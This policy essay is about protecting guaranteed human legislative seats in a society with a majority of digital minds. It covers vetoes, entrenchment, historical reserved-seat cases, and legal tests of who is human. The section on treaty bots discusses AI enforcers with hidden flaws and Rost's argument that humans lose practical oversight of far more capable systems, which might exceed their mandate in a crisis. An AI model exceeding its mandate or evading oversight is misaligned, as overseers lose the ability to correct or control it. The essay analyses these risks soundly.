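The constitution should also specify what happens after a veto. If last year's basic income continued automatically and rose with prices, humans could refuse a cut without stopping their own payments. The digital majority would have the same protection if essential taxes and spending on data centres also continued. Neither side could then use an expiry date as leverage, as the Turkish Cypriot members did in 1961.

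### Who decides whether a bill is covered?

Letting the human members decide when their veto applies would be quick, but Northern Ireland has tried something close to this. The Good Friday Agreement provided for a special committee to check petitions of concern against equality and human rights standards. CAJ's *Implementing the ‘Petition of Concern’* (2018) argues that the Assembly never applied this procedure as intended, largely because of how it wrote its own rules. In 2021 a witness told MPs that no petition had ever led to such a committee (Hansard, 2021), so 30 members' signatures were enough to require a cross-community vote.

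A body that represents both sides equally may be unable to decide. In October 2025, 31 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly challenged a decision by the economy minister, using a different kind of petition described in the Assembly's *Letter from Speaker to Members re Petition to refer a Ministerial Decision* (2025). The question went to the government, whose two leaders come from Sinn Féin and the DUP. They reported no consensus on whether the minister had broken the rules, or even on whether the decision was significant or controversial (Northern Ireland Assembly, *Minutes of Proceedings*, 2025).

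An outside judge can at least decide whether a group's objection qualifies. Under the Stormont Brake, Northern Ireland Assembly members can object to some new EU laws that would apply there, but the UK government decides whether the objection qualifies. In November 2026 it found that a DUP request did not meet the legal threshold, according to 4ni's *Alliance Criticises Failed DUP Stormont Brake Bid* (2026). Humans and digital minds might have no comparable outsider, since every possible judge would probably be one or the other. A foreign court might help if its own country had a different balance of power, but it could not enforce its rulings.

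Schwartz proposes a compromise for Northern Ireland that would fit design D well. Petitions on subjects such as flags, language and national identity would be presumed valid, but an opponent could defeat one by showing that the measure would do no appreciable harm to the petitioners' community. An expedited panel might hear the dispute. Schwartz thinks the petition against the Irish-language schools bill might have failed this test, because the claimed harm to unionists looked "strained". In evidence to MPs, CAJ suggested giving a similar job to Northern Ireland's Human Rights Commission (CAJ 2023).

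For humans, the presumption could cover the basic income, environmental standards and the guarantee itself. The digital majority would have to prove that a bill on these subjects was harmless, while on every other subject the human members would have to prove harm. The bill would wait until the panel decided, with a deadline so that neither side gained by delay. If the panel had equal numbers of human and digital judges, it might often split evenly, and the side with the burden of proof would then lose. A tie would uphold a human veto of a cut to the basic income but not of a data-centre repair bill.

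## Can the guarantee be protected from repeal?

A constitution can make guaranteed human seats almost impossible to repeal legally, but that may not be enough to keep them. Zimbabwe and Fiji gave strong legal protection to seats reserved by race, and both countries later abolished them. India's seats for the scheduled castes and tribes have existed since its first general election, even though they lapse every ten years unless parliament renews them.

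### Six legal tools

Suppose humans hold 30 seats in a house of 100. The constitution's drafters could protect those seats with one or more of these tools:

- A supermajority. If repeal needs two-thirds of all members, the humans can block it with four digital allies. If it needs three-quarters, they can block it alone.
- Consent of the protected group. Repeal also needs a majority, or more, of the human members.
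- Double entrenchment, which protects the protecting clause. Without it, the digital majority could first repeal the rule requiring human consent and then repeal the seats. The House of Lords lacked this protection in 1949, when the Commons used its override power to extend that same power.
- An unamendable clause, which no legal procedure can change. Germany's constitution protects human dignity and the country's division into states in this way.
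- An outside guarantor, usually a foreign country that promises to intervene. Guarantors have interests of their own. Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed Cyprus's constitution in 1960, and Turkey cited that treaty when it invaded in 1974.
- An expiry date, after which the guarantee lapses or becomes easier to repeal. This weakens the guarantee but may persuade the majority to accept it in the first place.

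Very strict amendment rules can also stop a country from fixing its mistakes. *Towards a United Future*, the report of a commission that reviewed Fiji's constitution in the 1990s, recommends amendment procedures that are slow and public and require wide consent, but do not "impede necessary or desirable change".

### Can an unamendable clause be amended?

The best-known permanent guarantee of representation is in Article V of the US constitution. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Small states feared that later amendments would take away their equal votes, so the constitutional convention added this rule in September 1787, two days before the delegates signed the constitution.

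Lawyers disagree about whether the other states could get around the rule in two steps, first passing an ordinary amendment that deletes it and then another that cuts Wyoming to one senator. Those who think this would be legal point out that deleting the rule would not change any state's vote, and that the drafters never said the rule itself could not be amended. Their opponents reply that the rule exists to protect a state from three-quarters of the others, so it would be almost worthless if three-quarters could delete it. The opponents' reading fits the rule's purpose better, but no court has had to decide the question.

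An amendment could avoid this argument by leaving every state with two senators but moving most of the Senate's powers elsewhere, much as Britain left the peers their seats in 1911 but took away their veto. A guarantee for humans would therefore have to protect the number of seats, the powers of the human members, and the guarantee itself.

Article V also protected the slave trade until 1808. Before then, no amendment could affect the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. Congress banned the trade from January 1, 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed it to.

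### Zimbabwe's 20 white seats

Zimbabwe's white seats also ended soon after their strongest protection expired. The 1979 Lancaster House agreement, which ended the war over white rule in Rhodesia, gave 20 of the 100 seats in the new House of Assembly to a separate roll of white, Coloured and Asian voters. According to the text in Politicsweb's *Zimbabwe's founding constitution*, for seven years only a unanimous House could change this, so a single member could block a repeal. After that, 70 votes were enough. The 20 white-roll members were 11 short of the 31 needed to block a repeal, and the Senate could delay one for only 180 days.

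The government announced its repeal bill in June 1987, soon after the seven years ended. Whites were by then less than 2% of the population, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zimbabwe Moves to Limit Whites' Role*. Many of them considered the seats an anachronism. Even former prime minister Ian Smith, who wanted to keep the seats, said, "We could never influence government."

Prime Minister Robert Mugabe's party had 67 votes, three short of the 70 needed to pass the bill ending reserved seats for whites. The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe ready to end reserved seats for whites* reported that critics suspected some white independents would support the bill in return for seats under the new system. In August, four white independents voted for it, giving Mugabe the votes he needed, according to the newspaper's *Zimbabwe whites lose special political status*. The other 80 members would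 choose who filled the 20 seats until the next election, so the ruling party could decide who represented the minority.

The agreement protected property rights in a similar way, but for ten years. That protection expired in April 1990, and parliament weakened landowners' right to compensation before the end of the year.

### Fiji's group vetoes

Fiji's 1997 constitution protected its reserved seats more strongly than Zimbabwe's did, and the protection had no expiry date. Fiji's two largest groups were indigenous Fijians and Indo-Fijians, most of whose ancestors had come from India as indentured labourers. After two coups in 1987, a new constitution reserved 37 of the 70 seats in parliament for ethnic Fijians, according to ConstitutionNet. Sitiveni Rabuka, who had led both coups, later became prime minister and negotiated a compromise with the Indo-Fijian leader Jai Ram Reddy. The house under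 the 1997 constitution had 71 seats, according to Commonwealth Governance's *Constitution of Fiji*. Ethnic Fijians elected 23, Indo-Fijians 19 and smaller communities four, while the other 25 were open to everyone.

Amendments to Fiji's constitution needed two-thirds of each house. Under the text in ICL's *Fiji > Constitution*, changing the rules for the ethnic Fijian seats also needed the votes of 15 of the 23 members who held them, and changing those for the Indo-Fijian seats needed 13 of 19. These vetoes were doubly entrenched, because removing either one needed the same votes. The Great Council of Chiefs, a body of indigenous leaders, appointed 14 senators, and nine of them had to approve any change to certain listed laws on indigenous land and administration.

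Nobody ever repealed these guarantees by the prescribed procedure. *The sad death of Fiji's 1997 Constitution* (Fraenkel 2025) recounts how George Speight led a coup in 2000 in the name of indigenous rights, and the military commander, Frank Bainimarama, declared the constitution abolished. Judges restored it the following year. Bainimarama seized power in 2006, and when the Court of Appeal ruled his government illegal in 2009, the regime abolished the constitution the next day. It abolished the chiefs' council by decree in 2012 (Lawson 2015) and imposed a constitution with no communal seats in 2013.

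Fiji's 2013 constitution was also very hard to amend. An amendment needed the votes of three-quarters of parliament and, in a referendum, three-quarters of all registered voters, and no amendment could weaken these rules. The *Constitution (Amendment) Bill 2025* (Parliament of Fiji, 2025) would have deleted that ban, lowered the parliamentary threshold to two-thirds and dropped the referendum. The bill won 40 votes in March 2025, one too few to pass, according to RNZ (2025).

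The government then argued before the Supreme Court that rules which effectively prohibited all amendments were inconsistent with the constitution's commitment to democracy, as International IDEA summarises. In August 2025 the court lowered the requirement for amendments to two-thirds of parliament and a simple majority in a referendum. Fraenkel points out that many people had defended the old threshold because only one that high could give the Indo-Fijian minority a veto. The minority therefore lost this protection through a court opinion, after the attempt to amend the constitution had failed. The court kept the immunity from prosecution for those behind the 1987 and 2000 coups, according to RNZ's *Fiji Supreme Court advises lowering requirements for amending 2013 Constitution* (2025).

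A digital majority could make a similar argument in court, and it would be stronger if 0.1% of citizens could block a change that everyone else wanted.

### India's renewals

India's constitution originally reserved seats for the scheduled castes and tribes for only ten years. It also let the president nominate up to two members of the lower house from the Anglo-Indian community, whose members are of mixed European and Indian descent. Parliament renewed both arrangements every decade until January 2020, when it extended the caste and tribe seats to 2030 and let the Anglo-Indian nominations lapse.

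The government justified ending the nominations by citing the 2011 census, which counted only 296 Anglo-Indians. Their organisations said the true number was far higher, but even several hundred thousand would be a tiny share of India's electorate, so no party risked much. The scheduled castes and tribes, by contrast, are about a quarter of the population and hold 131 of the 543 elected seats. Few parties would want to tell those voters that their seats were ending, even though studies disagree about how much the seats have helped them.

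### What separates the guarantees that lasted?

| Guarantee | Legal protection | Group's share of population | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Senate votes for small US states | Consent of each state affected | 18% in the 26 smallest states | In force since 1789 |
| Māori electorates | None beyond ordinary law | Under 20% | In force since 1867 |
| India's scheduled caste and tribe seats | Lapse unless renewed every ten years | About 25% | Renewed until 2030 |
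| India's Anglo-Indian seats | Lapsed unless renewed every ten years | Far below 1% | Ended in 2020 |
| Zimbabwe's white seats | Unanimity for seven years, then 70% | 1% to 2% | Ended in 1987 |
| Fiji's communal seats | Two-thirds of each house, plus vetoes for the main groups | Two groups of over 40% each | Ended in 2009 |

The size of the protected group explains the outcomes better than legal protection does. Fiji's guarantee had some of the strongest legal protection and did not last, while the Māori electorates have lasted without any. The three guarantees that lasted belong to groups whose votes larger parties want. Fiji's groups were also large, but an army does not depend on votes. A guarantee seems to need a majority that would lose something by repealing it, and armed forces that obey the constitution.

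Six cases are weak evidence for any pattern. The two smallest groups are both among the three that lost their seats, but this would happen by chance one time in five even if size made no difference. The cases also differ in many other ways. White Zimbabweans had recently ruled the country and had little public sympathy, and nobody has seriously tested the American rule.

If the pattern is real, humans would be at risk of losing their guaranteed seats. At 0.1% of the population, they would be closer in share to the Anglo-Indians, who lost theirs, than to any group that kept its seats.

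### More attempts in less time

Digital politics could also put a guarantee to the test much more often. If each attempt at repeal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the guarantee survives n attempts with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If each attempt to repeal the guarantee has a 1% chance of success, the guarantee survives 100 attempts with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. This probability depends on the number of attempts, not the time they take. A human legislature that tried once a year would take a century to make 100 attempts, while a digital legislature might make them in a year. For the guarantee to have a 90% chance of surviving 100 attempts, each attempt's chance of success would have to be only about 0.1%.

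Real attempts are not independent, and nobody would know the chance that any one of them succeeds. Suppose the guarantee is equally likely to be unbreakable or to have a 2% chance of breaking at each attempt. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but the chance of surviving 100 attempts is 57%. Each failed attempt would be some evidence that the guarantee was strong, but the majority could also learn from its failures.

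The constitution could limit how often repeal can be attempted, for example by allowing only one repeal bill every ten years. A human who lived for 80 years would then see eight attempts. If each had a 1% chance of success, the guarantee would have a 92% chance of surviving them all. But the digital population might grow a thousandfold between attempts, so the chance of success would probably rise.

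A limit of this kind would not prevent coups. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property keep happening at their historical rate but on digital timescales, a human would have to live through implausibly many. Fiji had four coups in the 20 years after May 1987. At a thousand times that pace, it would have one about every two days. Soldiers, buildings and power stations would not speed up that much, but even a tenfold increase would mean a coup every six months.

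### A digital majority that wants to keep the guarantee

Under Shulman and Bostrom's plan, a supermajority of digital minds would support the protections and so would not want to repeal them. People would design these minds to have good lives and to pass their support on to the generations they created. The plan would need fewer supporters if the protections were also entrenched. If repeal needed two-thirds of a 100-member house, for example, 30 human members and four loyal digital members could together block it. Stopping a coup would take far more support outside the legislature.

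It may be wrong to engineer a mind's preferences so that it consents. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to genetically engineering eggs or sperm to give children particular dispositions, which many people would find more troubling than teaching children to respect existing institutions. But they say the cases differ because parents could leave a child's natural dispositions alone, while a programmer has to give an AI some preferences. They add that an engineered human might have deeper desires that conflict with the added one, while a digital mind could perhaps be designed without that conflict.

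The first difference shows that programmers cannot avoid choosing, but not that they may choose whatever benefits their own group. Shulman and Bostrom also think the arrangement would be easier to defend if the digital minds endorsed it. But designers could also make digital minds that endorse an unjust arrangement, so the endorsement would be poor evidence that this one was fair. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman make the related point that informed consent does not reliably protect an AI's interests if the consent has been engineered.

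Robo-Elon also created voters to support his own side when he made his million duplicates. If humans are allowed to do this to protect their seats, a company could reasonably ask why it isn't allowed to do the same to protect its profits.

The supporters might not stay in the majority either. Suppose they begin as 90% of digital citizens and double every year, while the other 10% grow by a factor of 2.2 every year. The others would outnumber them within 24 years. To prevent this, the state would have to control who could make copies and how quickly. Guaranteed seats were attractive partly because they avoided such control.

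### AI systems that enforce the constitution

Bostrom and Shulman's other idea is to build "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce agreements permanently. Exact copies of a mind committed to minority rights could guard a constitution as long as their hardware ran. They would not want promotion or change their views with age, as human judges might. Bostrom and Shulman note that the same technology could make a tyranny permanent.

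Two sides that distrust each other would both have to trust the enforcer. They could build it together, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that this fails if one side inserts a hidden flaw that the other cannot detect. Alternatively, the less sophisticated side could design it and the more sophisticated side inspect it. This fails if the less sophisticated side cannot design a capable enough system, which for many purposes would need at least human-level intelligence.

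Humans would probably be the less sophisticated side, so they would do better to build an enforcer for the guarantee before digital minds far surpassed them. But the enforcer would then have to resist attacks by much more capable minds for centuries. If all the enforcers were exact copies of one another, one security flaw could disable them all.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) argues that theories of government assume that the rulers and the ruled have roughly comparable minds. A legislature can oversee a central bank by reading its minutes, questioning its governor or replacing the governor, and if one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. If the institution is vastly more capable than its overseers, all three checks weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge its work. Three independent checks that each miss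 an abuse 10% of the time will all miss it only 0.1% of the time, but if they always fail together, they will all miss it 10% of the time.

Rost applies this argument to a single superintelligent system with a limited mandate, such as verifying compliance with a treaty, so it is relevant to treaty bots. Humans might have the legal right to override the system but not the practical ability. Rost expects this problem even if the system is trying to do its job. A crisis could also lead it to exceed its mandate, and humans might approve afterwards because the results were good.

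The argument is theoretical, and Rost acknowledges several limits. Multiple systems that checked one another might avoid some of the problems. If an AI's reasoning is hidden only because current tools are poor, better tools could restore oversight. Rost also suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge it by results. An enforcer whose only job was to refuse to register a repeal unless 16 of the 30 human members had signed it would be much easier to check than one that decided what was fair to humans. It would also be easier to get around, since the majority could set up a different register.

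### What happened when AI agents wrote constitutions

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) ran 40 sessions in April 2026 in which AI agents drafted a constitution for a nation of AIs in a virtual world. They used six families of language models, and in each session one model played every part. Five debaters, including a libertarian and a communitarian, proposed articles, responded to one another and voted on a text drafted by a neutral secretary. Half of the sessions added an authoritarian character. Separately, half described the virtual world as open to humans and half as closed to them.

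The agents wrote 627 clauses across 40 constitutions. Only 33 clauses, in 13 of the constitutions, mentioned humans. Nine of the 20 constitutions for open worlds mentioned humans, compared with four of the 20 for closed worlds, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Gemini and Mistral models wrote 27 of the 33 clauses. All 40 constitutions prohibited something like digital slavery, and most protected vulnerable agents.

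This is weak evidence about how digital minds would treat humans. The instructions cast humans as visitors to a world that AIs owned, and the list of rights and duties to draft did not mention humans. The models were role-playing and had no stake in the result, and several were small or already dated. The debates also did not always work as intended. In two of the model families, the authoritarian character voted for every provision.

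Ricaud and Galushko conclude that protections for humans will not reliably appear unless someone asks for them. The experiment therefore suggests a risk of neglect more than hostility, and it supports writing human guarantees into a constitution before digital minds help draft one.

One constitution also had a clause meant to prevent something like swamping among the AIs themselves. It let each agent use at most 2% of its daily computing power to copy itself, and copying beyond routine maintenance needed approval from 70% of a group of designated agents. By Ricaud and Galushko's measure, this was the only one of the 627 clauses extremely far from both human constitutions and existing digital-rights law.

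## Who would count as human?

A country that reserved 30 of its 100 seats for humans would need a legal test of who is human. Almost everyone alive today would pass any sensible test, but uploads and people with partly artificial brains might not. If digital minds outnumbered humans by a thousand to one, a person who lost human status on being uploaded would keep their vote but lose more than 99% of their representation.

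### Five tests and six cases

The law could use any of these tests, alone or together:

- Biological body. The candidate has a living human body, with a brain made at least partly of living neurons.
- Birth or descent. The candidate grew from a human embryo.
- Continuity. The candidate is the same person as someone who was once born, judged by memory and character.
- Registration. The candidate was on a register of humans when it closed on a fixed date.
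- Self-declaration. The candidate claims to be human.

| Case | Biological body | Birth or descent | Continuity | Registration | Self-declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload whose original has died | Fails | Fails | Passes, if uploading is a form of survival | Passes only if it inherits the original's entry | Passes |
| Upload whose original is alive | Fails | Fails | Disputed, since two minds claim one identity | Fails, since the original still holds the entry | Passes |
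| The upload's thousandth copy | Fails | Fails | As good a claim as the first copy's | Passes only if every copy inherits the entry | Passes |
| Person with an implant that does part of their thinking | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless the implant greatly changes them | Passes | Passes |
| Person whose neurons have been replaced step by step | Passes until the last neuron goes | Passes | Probably passes | Passes | Passes |
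| Child raised from an edited embryo | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails if born after the date | Passes |

Registration cannot work alone, because it would exclude every child born after the register closed. It is more useful as evidence. Officials could record who was human before anyone had a reason to lie about it, then add the children of people on the register.

Self-declaration, which works for New Zealand's Māori roll, would let in any AI that wanted the extra representation that comes with the human roll.

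### Which cases are near?

Children from gene-edited embryos already exist. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third child followed.

Brain implants exist too, but they do very little of anyone's thinking. The company Neuralink had 21 people in its trials by January 2026. Its device reads brain signals so that a paralysed person can control a computer. In February 2025, US regulators approved a Medtronic stimulator for Parkinson's disease that adjusts itself in response to brain activity. The closest thing to a thinking implant may be an experimental memory aid. In a 2018 study, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded patterns of brain activity in epilepsy patients as they formed memories, then used electrodes to play similar patterns back. The patients' recall improved by about a third.

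Replacing a whole brain step by step is much more remote. Nobody has replaced a person's neurons one after another with electronic ones. In two small trials published in 2025, surgeons gave 19 people with Parkinson's disease brain cells grown in a laboratory, but these were living cells, so the patients would still count as human under a biological test.

Uploading a human is also a remote prospect. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and a wiring diagram does not include everything an emulation would need. AI may speed up this research considerably, so these figures are a poor guide to when uploading might become possible.

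The first human uploads would probably have no living original, because the most detailed scanning methods cut a dead brain into thin slices.

### Admitting or excluding uploads

The continuity test would treat at least some uploads as human. Bostrom and Shulman support this because they think a brain emulation can count as survival for the person emulated, much as waking from a coma does. But every copy of an upload remembers the same birth, so a thousand copies would have equally good claims to being human.

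If uploads counted as human, copying could swamp the human roll just as it could the general electorate. If one upload and all its copies were each copied once a year, there would be 134 million of them after 27 years, more than the country's 100 million biological humans. Uploads could then win all 30 human seats, even if no AI were on the human roll.

Excluding uploads would avoid this, but it would be hard on individuals. Suppose a dying member of the human chamber arranges to be uploaded. The upload remembers the member's campaign promises and could finish the term, but the seat would legally be vacant. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on. They add that equal status does not always require equal treatment, and that digital minds may need different rules on reproduction because they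 are easier to copy.

The strongest reason to exclude uploads is that they would no longer share the needs that the seats are meant to protect. An upload doesn't eat or breathe, so it could vote to cut the basic income to the price of electricity without suffering from the cut. But the seats might also exist to keep a promise made to humans when they agreed to share power, and uploading would not obviously cancel that promise. The drafters would have to decide what the seats are for before they could choose between requiring a biological body and requiring only continuity with a person who once had one.

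### One right for each original person

A compromise would give everyone who was ever born one place on the human roll, with the right to vote and stand for a seat. People would keep this place after uploading but share it with all their copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggested something similar for copies' votes in general. In a later paper, Bostrom and Shulman add that closely related AIs might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, just as people remain responsible for what they did when younger.

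Making the copies of an uploaded person share one vote would stop them from swamping the human roll, but a seat is harder to divide than a vote. The copies could choose one of themselves to stand, but those that had changed most since the upload might feel the winner did not represent them.

If the original is still alive, the right should probably stay with the original. Otherwise a thief who stole a brain scan and ran 99 copies of it could reduce the victim's vote to a hundredth.

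Uploads could still gradually outnumber biological humans, because they need not die. Suppose the biological population stays constant, people live L years on average, and a fraction u of them upload when they die. After t years, uploads hold

u × t / (L + u × t)

of all the rights on the human roll. If people live 80 years and half of them upload, uploads will hold half of the rights after 160 years. If everyone uploads, it will take 80 years. This is much slower than swamping by copies, but it would eventually have the same result.

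A time limit would cap the share of these rights that uploads could hold. If the right lapsed 20 years after the body died, that share could never exceed 20%, even if everyone uploaded. A member who died in office and was uploaded could finish the term and stand again, but would eventually lose human status regardless of conduct or abilities.

An upload would also have to prove whom it was copied from. Its memories would be weak evidence, since an AI trained on a dead person's letters and recordings might be able to imitate those memories. The company that made the scan might be the only witness and might have an interest in the result. The state would need to supervise each scan and record it as it happens.

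### Partly artificial brains

A biological test also needs a limit on how much of a brain can be hardware. Requiring most of the neurons to be biological would produce strange results, because about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, which is much more important for reasoning and language. A person with an entirely artificial cortex would therefore keep about 80% of their neurons and pass the test, while someone with an artificial cerebellum and an untouched cortex would fail it.

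Any percentage cutoff would also require officials to examine members' brains, perhaps after every operation. The Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, a research group, lists brain implants and "blended" human-digital minds among the technologies the law may not be ready for.

A simpler rule would give people human status at birth and let them keep it until their body dies. Nobody would lose a seat because of medical treatment. The rule would even cover someone whose whole brain had been replaced by hardware, as long as the rest of the body was alive, which may seem too generous. It would not reopen the copying problem, though, because each body would carry only one right and copies of the artificial brain would get none.

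The edited child would count as human under this rule, however many genes the parents had changed. But a digital government could create large numbers of biological children in artificial wombs and have robots raise them. A hundred million of these children could match the existing human electorate in 18 years. They would be less of a threat than copied uploads because they would need food and clean air like other humans. Still, their upbringing might make them loyal to the government that created them.

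Descent also raises a question of principle. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the American states that deny AI personhood also have laws declaring embryos to be people. If an embryo is a person because of what it could become, it is not obvious why an AI's potential should not count too. Alexander and Caviola report that Thaddeus Claggett, the Ohio legislator behind one bill to deny AI personhood, believes an AI's abilities are irrelevant because only humans are made in God's image. That belief would not settle whether an upload is still the human it was copied from.

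### The wording of American exclusion bills

Claggett's bill, Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, would cover uploads almost by accident. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" and produces outputs by computational methods. An upload fits that description, so Ohio law would treat it as nonsentient for all purposes, and it could not marry, own property or run a company. Anything it earned would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, possibly the company that hosted it.

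The bill is less clear about implants. A device that did part of someone's thinking would probably count as an AI system, while its wearer would presumably remain a "natural person". But the bill does not define that term or specify how to classify someone whose brain is mostly hardware. It also designates no tribunal or agency to decide such cases, so they would probably go to the ordinary courts, where an upload might be unable to sue because it was not a legal person.

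An Ohio House committee held three hearings on the bill, the last on November 13, 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*, but had not approved it by July 2026. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state was unlikely to adopt AI rules before legislators' December deadline. If the bill misses that deadline, legislators will have to reintroduce it.

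The first draft of a Tennessee bill defined a natural person as "an individual living member of the species, homo sapiens" and defined life by capacities such as growth and reproduction, according to Legilist's *SB 837*. The Senate removed these definitions. According to FastDemocracy's summary, the law enacted in April 2026 provides only that a "person" does not include AI, an algorithm, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. This wording excludes an upload but does little to settle whether a living person with hardware in their brain counts as a person.

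Legislators probably never considered most of these cases. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* defines a person the same way Ohio's bill does. The Regulatory Review found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri shared a list of 11 excluded categories and definitions copied from Utah's law. Washington's list includes AI with weather and atmospheric gases. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on these bills, reports that legislators had little input from experts on AI or consciousness. The bills are therefore useful as examples of wording but poor evidence of what legislators would decide about uploads if they considered them.

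### People who fit no group

A constitution that reserves offices for named groups can exclude citizens who belong to none of them. Bosnia's constitution reserved the three-member presidency and the upper house of parliament for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. The best-known challenge is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009). Dervo Sejdić is Roma and Jakob Finci is Jewish, so neither could stand for these offices, even though Finci was Bosnia's ambassador to Switzerland.

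Under the rule, candidates declared their own group. They did not have to meet an objective test, such as ancestry or language, or be accepted by the group. Anyone who declined to declare a group could not hold the reserved offices. Sejdić and Finci could have qualified by declaring an identity they did not hold.

The court ruled for them by 14 votes to 3 on the upper house and 16 to 1 on the presidency. It accepted that the rule had helped end a brutal war, but found that total exclusion was no longer proportionate. Bosnia had become more stable, and there were ways to share power without shutting other citizens out. For example, the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutions, had suggested limiting how many seats each main group could hold instead of dividing all the seats among them.

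A digital-majority country could similarly cap the number of seats held by AIs, leaving the other seats open to anyone the law could not classify. Nobody would have to claim a false identity, but uploads would need their own cap.

Sejdić and Finci won their case but did not get onto the ballot, because only Bosnia's parliament could change the constitution. OHR's *Claim* shows that the office of the international High Representative was still urging parliament to act after the 2022 election. A court ruling in favour of an excluded upload might likewise have little effect if the human members could block the necessary amendment.

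Self-declaration also let in people who did not belong. Hina, Croatia's news agency, reported that five Bosnian politicians admitted they "became Croats overnight" to help a party and its allies take power.

### Who decides, and on what evidence?

South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking province in Italy, also relies on self-declaration. It shares out public jobs among German, Italian and Ladin speakers and guarantees Ladin speakers a seat on the provincial council. Residents declare their own group, and nobody checks whether they are telling the truth. People who feel they belong to none of the three can declare themselves "other", but they must still choose one of the three to claim rights that depend on group membership. In 1995 the Green politician Alexander Langer could not run for mayor of Bolzano because he had refused to declare a group.

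A change of group takes years to come into effect, which discourages people from switching for a single job or election but would not discourage an AI that could wait indefinitely.

Finland has a stricter test. Its Sámi Parliament represents the indigenous Sámi and advises the government but cannot make laws. To join its electoral roll, people had to consider themselves Sámi and show one of three things: that they, a parent or a grandparent had learnt Sámi as a first language, that an ancestor appeared as a "Lapp" in old land or tax registers, or that a parent was or could have been on the roll.

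The Sámi Parliament's electoral committee decided who qualified, but applicants could eventually appeal to Finland's Supreme Administrative Court. In 2015 the court added 93 people whom the Sámi institutions had rejected, often giving great weight to how strongly they identified as Sámi. Many Sámi feared that people from the Finnish majority would gradually take over their parliament. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee found that the court's approach had violated Sámi political rights. But in 2024 the court annulled the previous year's election because the Sámi institutions had unlawfully kept people off the roll, and the Sámi had to vote again.

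In 2025, Finland's parliament changed the law to drop the test based on old registers, rely more on the family's language, and create a separate board to hear appeals before they could reach the court.

| Rule | Who decides | Evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia's reserved offices | The candidate | A declaration on the candidate list | Courts can review the exclusion of people who declare no group |
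| South Tyrol's language groups | The resident | A declaration | No check on whether it is true |
| Finland's Sámi roll | A committee of the Sámi Parliament | Self-identification and family history | A separate board, then the Supreme Administrative Court in some cases |
| Ohio's HB 469 (not passed) | Nobody named | A definition of AI | None in the bill |

The closest precedent for a human roll is Finland's Sámi electoral roll, where the dispute was about whether outsiders could swamp the group by being counted as members. If human members decided who was human, they could disqualify a rival with a brain implant, while judges chosen by the digital majority could admit enough uploads to take over the human seats. A human committee could make the first decision and an independent board could hear appeals, both following a written test. Neither should be able to admit someone just because they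 strongly identified as human.

Under a rule that human status lasts from birth until bodily death, a person with a body would need only a birth record and proof that they were still alive. People without records, such as refugees, could use witnesses or a DNA test.

Officials should give the benefit of the doubt to anyone with a living human body. Wrongly admitting one person would add one voter to a roll of 100 million, while wrongly excluding that person would take away almost all their representation. Officials should be much stricter with software, because a single mistaken ruling could admit every copy of a mind.

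## Who should elect the human members, and could they be captured?

A reliable test of who is human would keep digital minds out of the human seats, but it would not determine whom the human members answer to. Members who want to be re-elected have to please voters, and they also depend on donors and advisers. If digital minds filled all those roles, humans could hold every reserved seat without representing human interests.

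### Who may sit and who may vote

A constitution can restrict who stands for a seat, who votes for it, or both.

| | Only the group votes | Everyone votes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the group may sit | Cyprus's House of Representatives under the 1960 constitution | India's scheduled caste and tribe seats, Lebanon's parliament |
| Anyone may sit | New Zealand's Māori electorates since 1967 | Ordinary seats |

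The arrangements in which only the group votes are separate electorates, and those in which everyone votes are joint electorates.

The Indian jurist B. R. Ambedkar, who belonged to a caste treated as untouchable, gave a reason to restrict who may hold reserved seats. He argued in *What Congress and Gandhi Have Done to the Untouchables* that even the "best" man from a governing class shares its sympathies and antipathies, so he may be the worst choice to represent the people beneath it.

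Humans might want to be allowed to elect a digital representative, who could read and debate as fast as the other members. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a hypothetical huge legislature in which every citizen has a personal AI that debates and votes for them. It also warns that a proxy might favour the company that built it or be hacked, and that citizens who leave politics to proxies might lose the habit of forming their own views. These risks would be worse in a small chamber, where copies of one compromised system could fill all 30 seats. It seems safer to reserve the seats for humans and let them consult digital advisers, though they would then depend on those advisers.

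### Ambedkar, Gandhi and the Poona Pact

Ambedkar was also at the centre of the best-known dispute over who should vote for reserved seats. In August 1932, when Britain ruled India, the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, announced the Communal Award. It gave the "Depressed Classes", now the scheduled castes, 71 seats in provincial legislatures by the usual count (78 by Ambedkar's). Only Depressed Class voters would elect the members for these seats, and they would keep a second vote in the general constituencies. MacDonald had considered letting everyone vote for the reserved seats but concluded that higher-caste majorities would then choose almost all the members.

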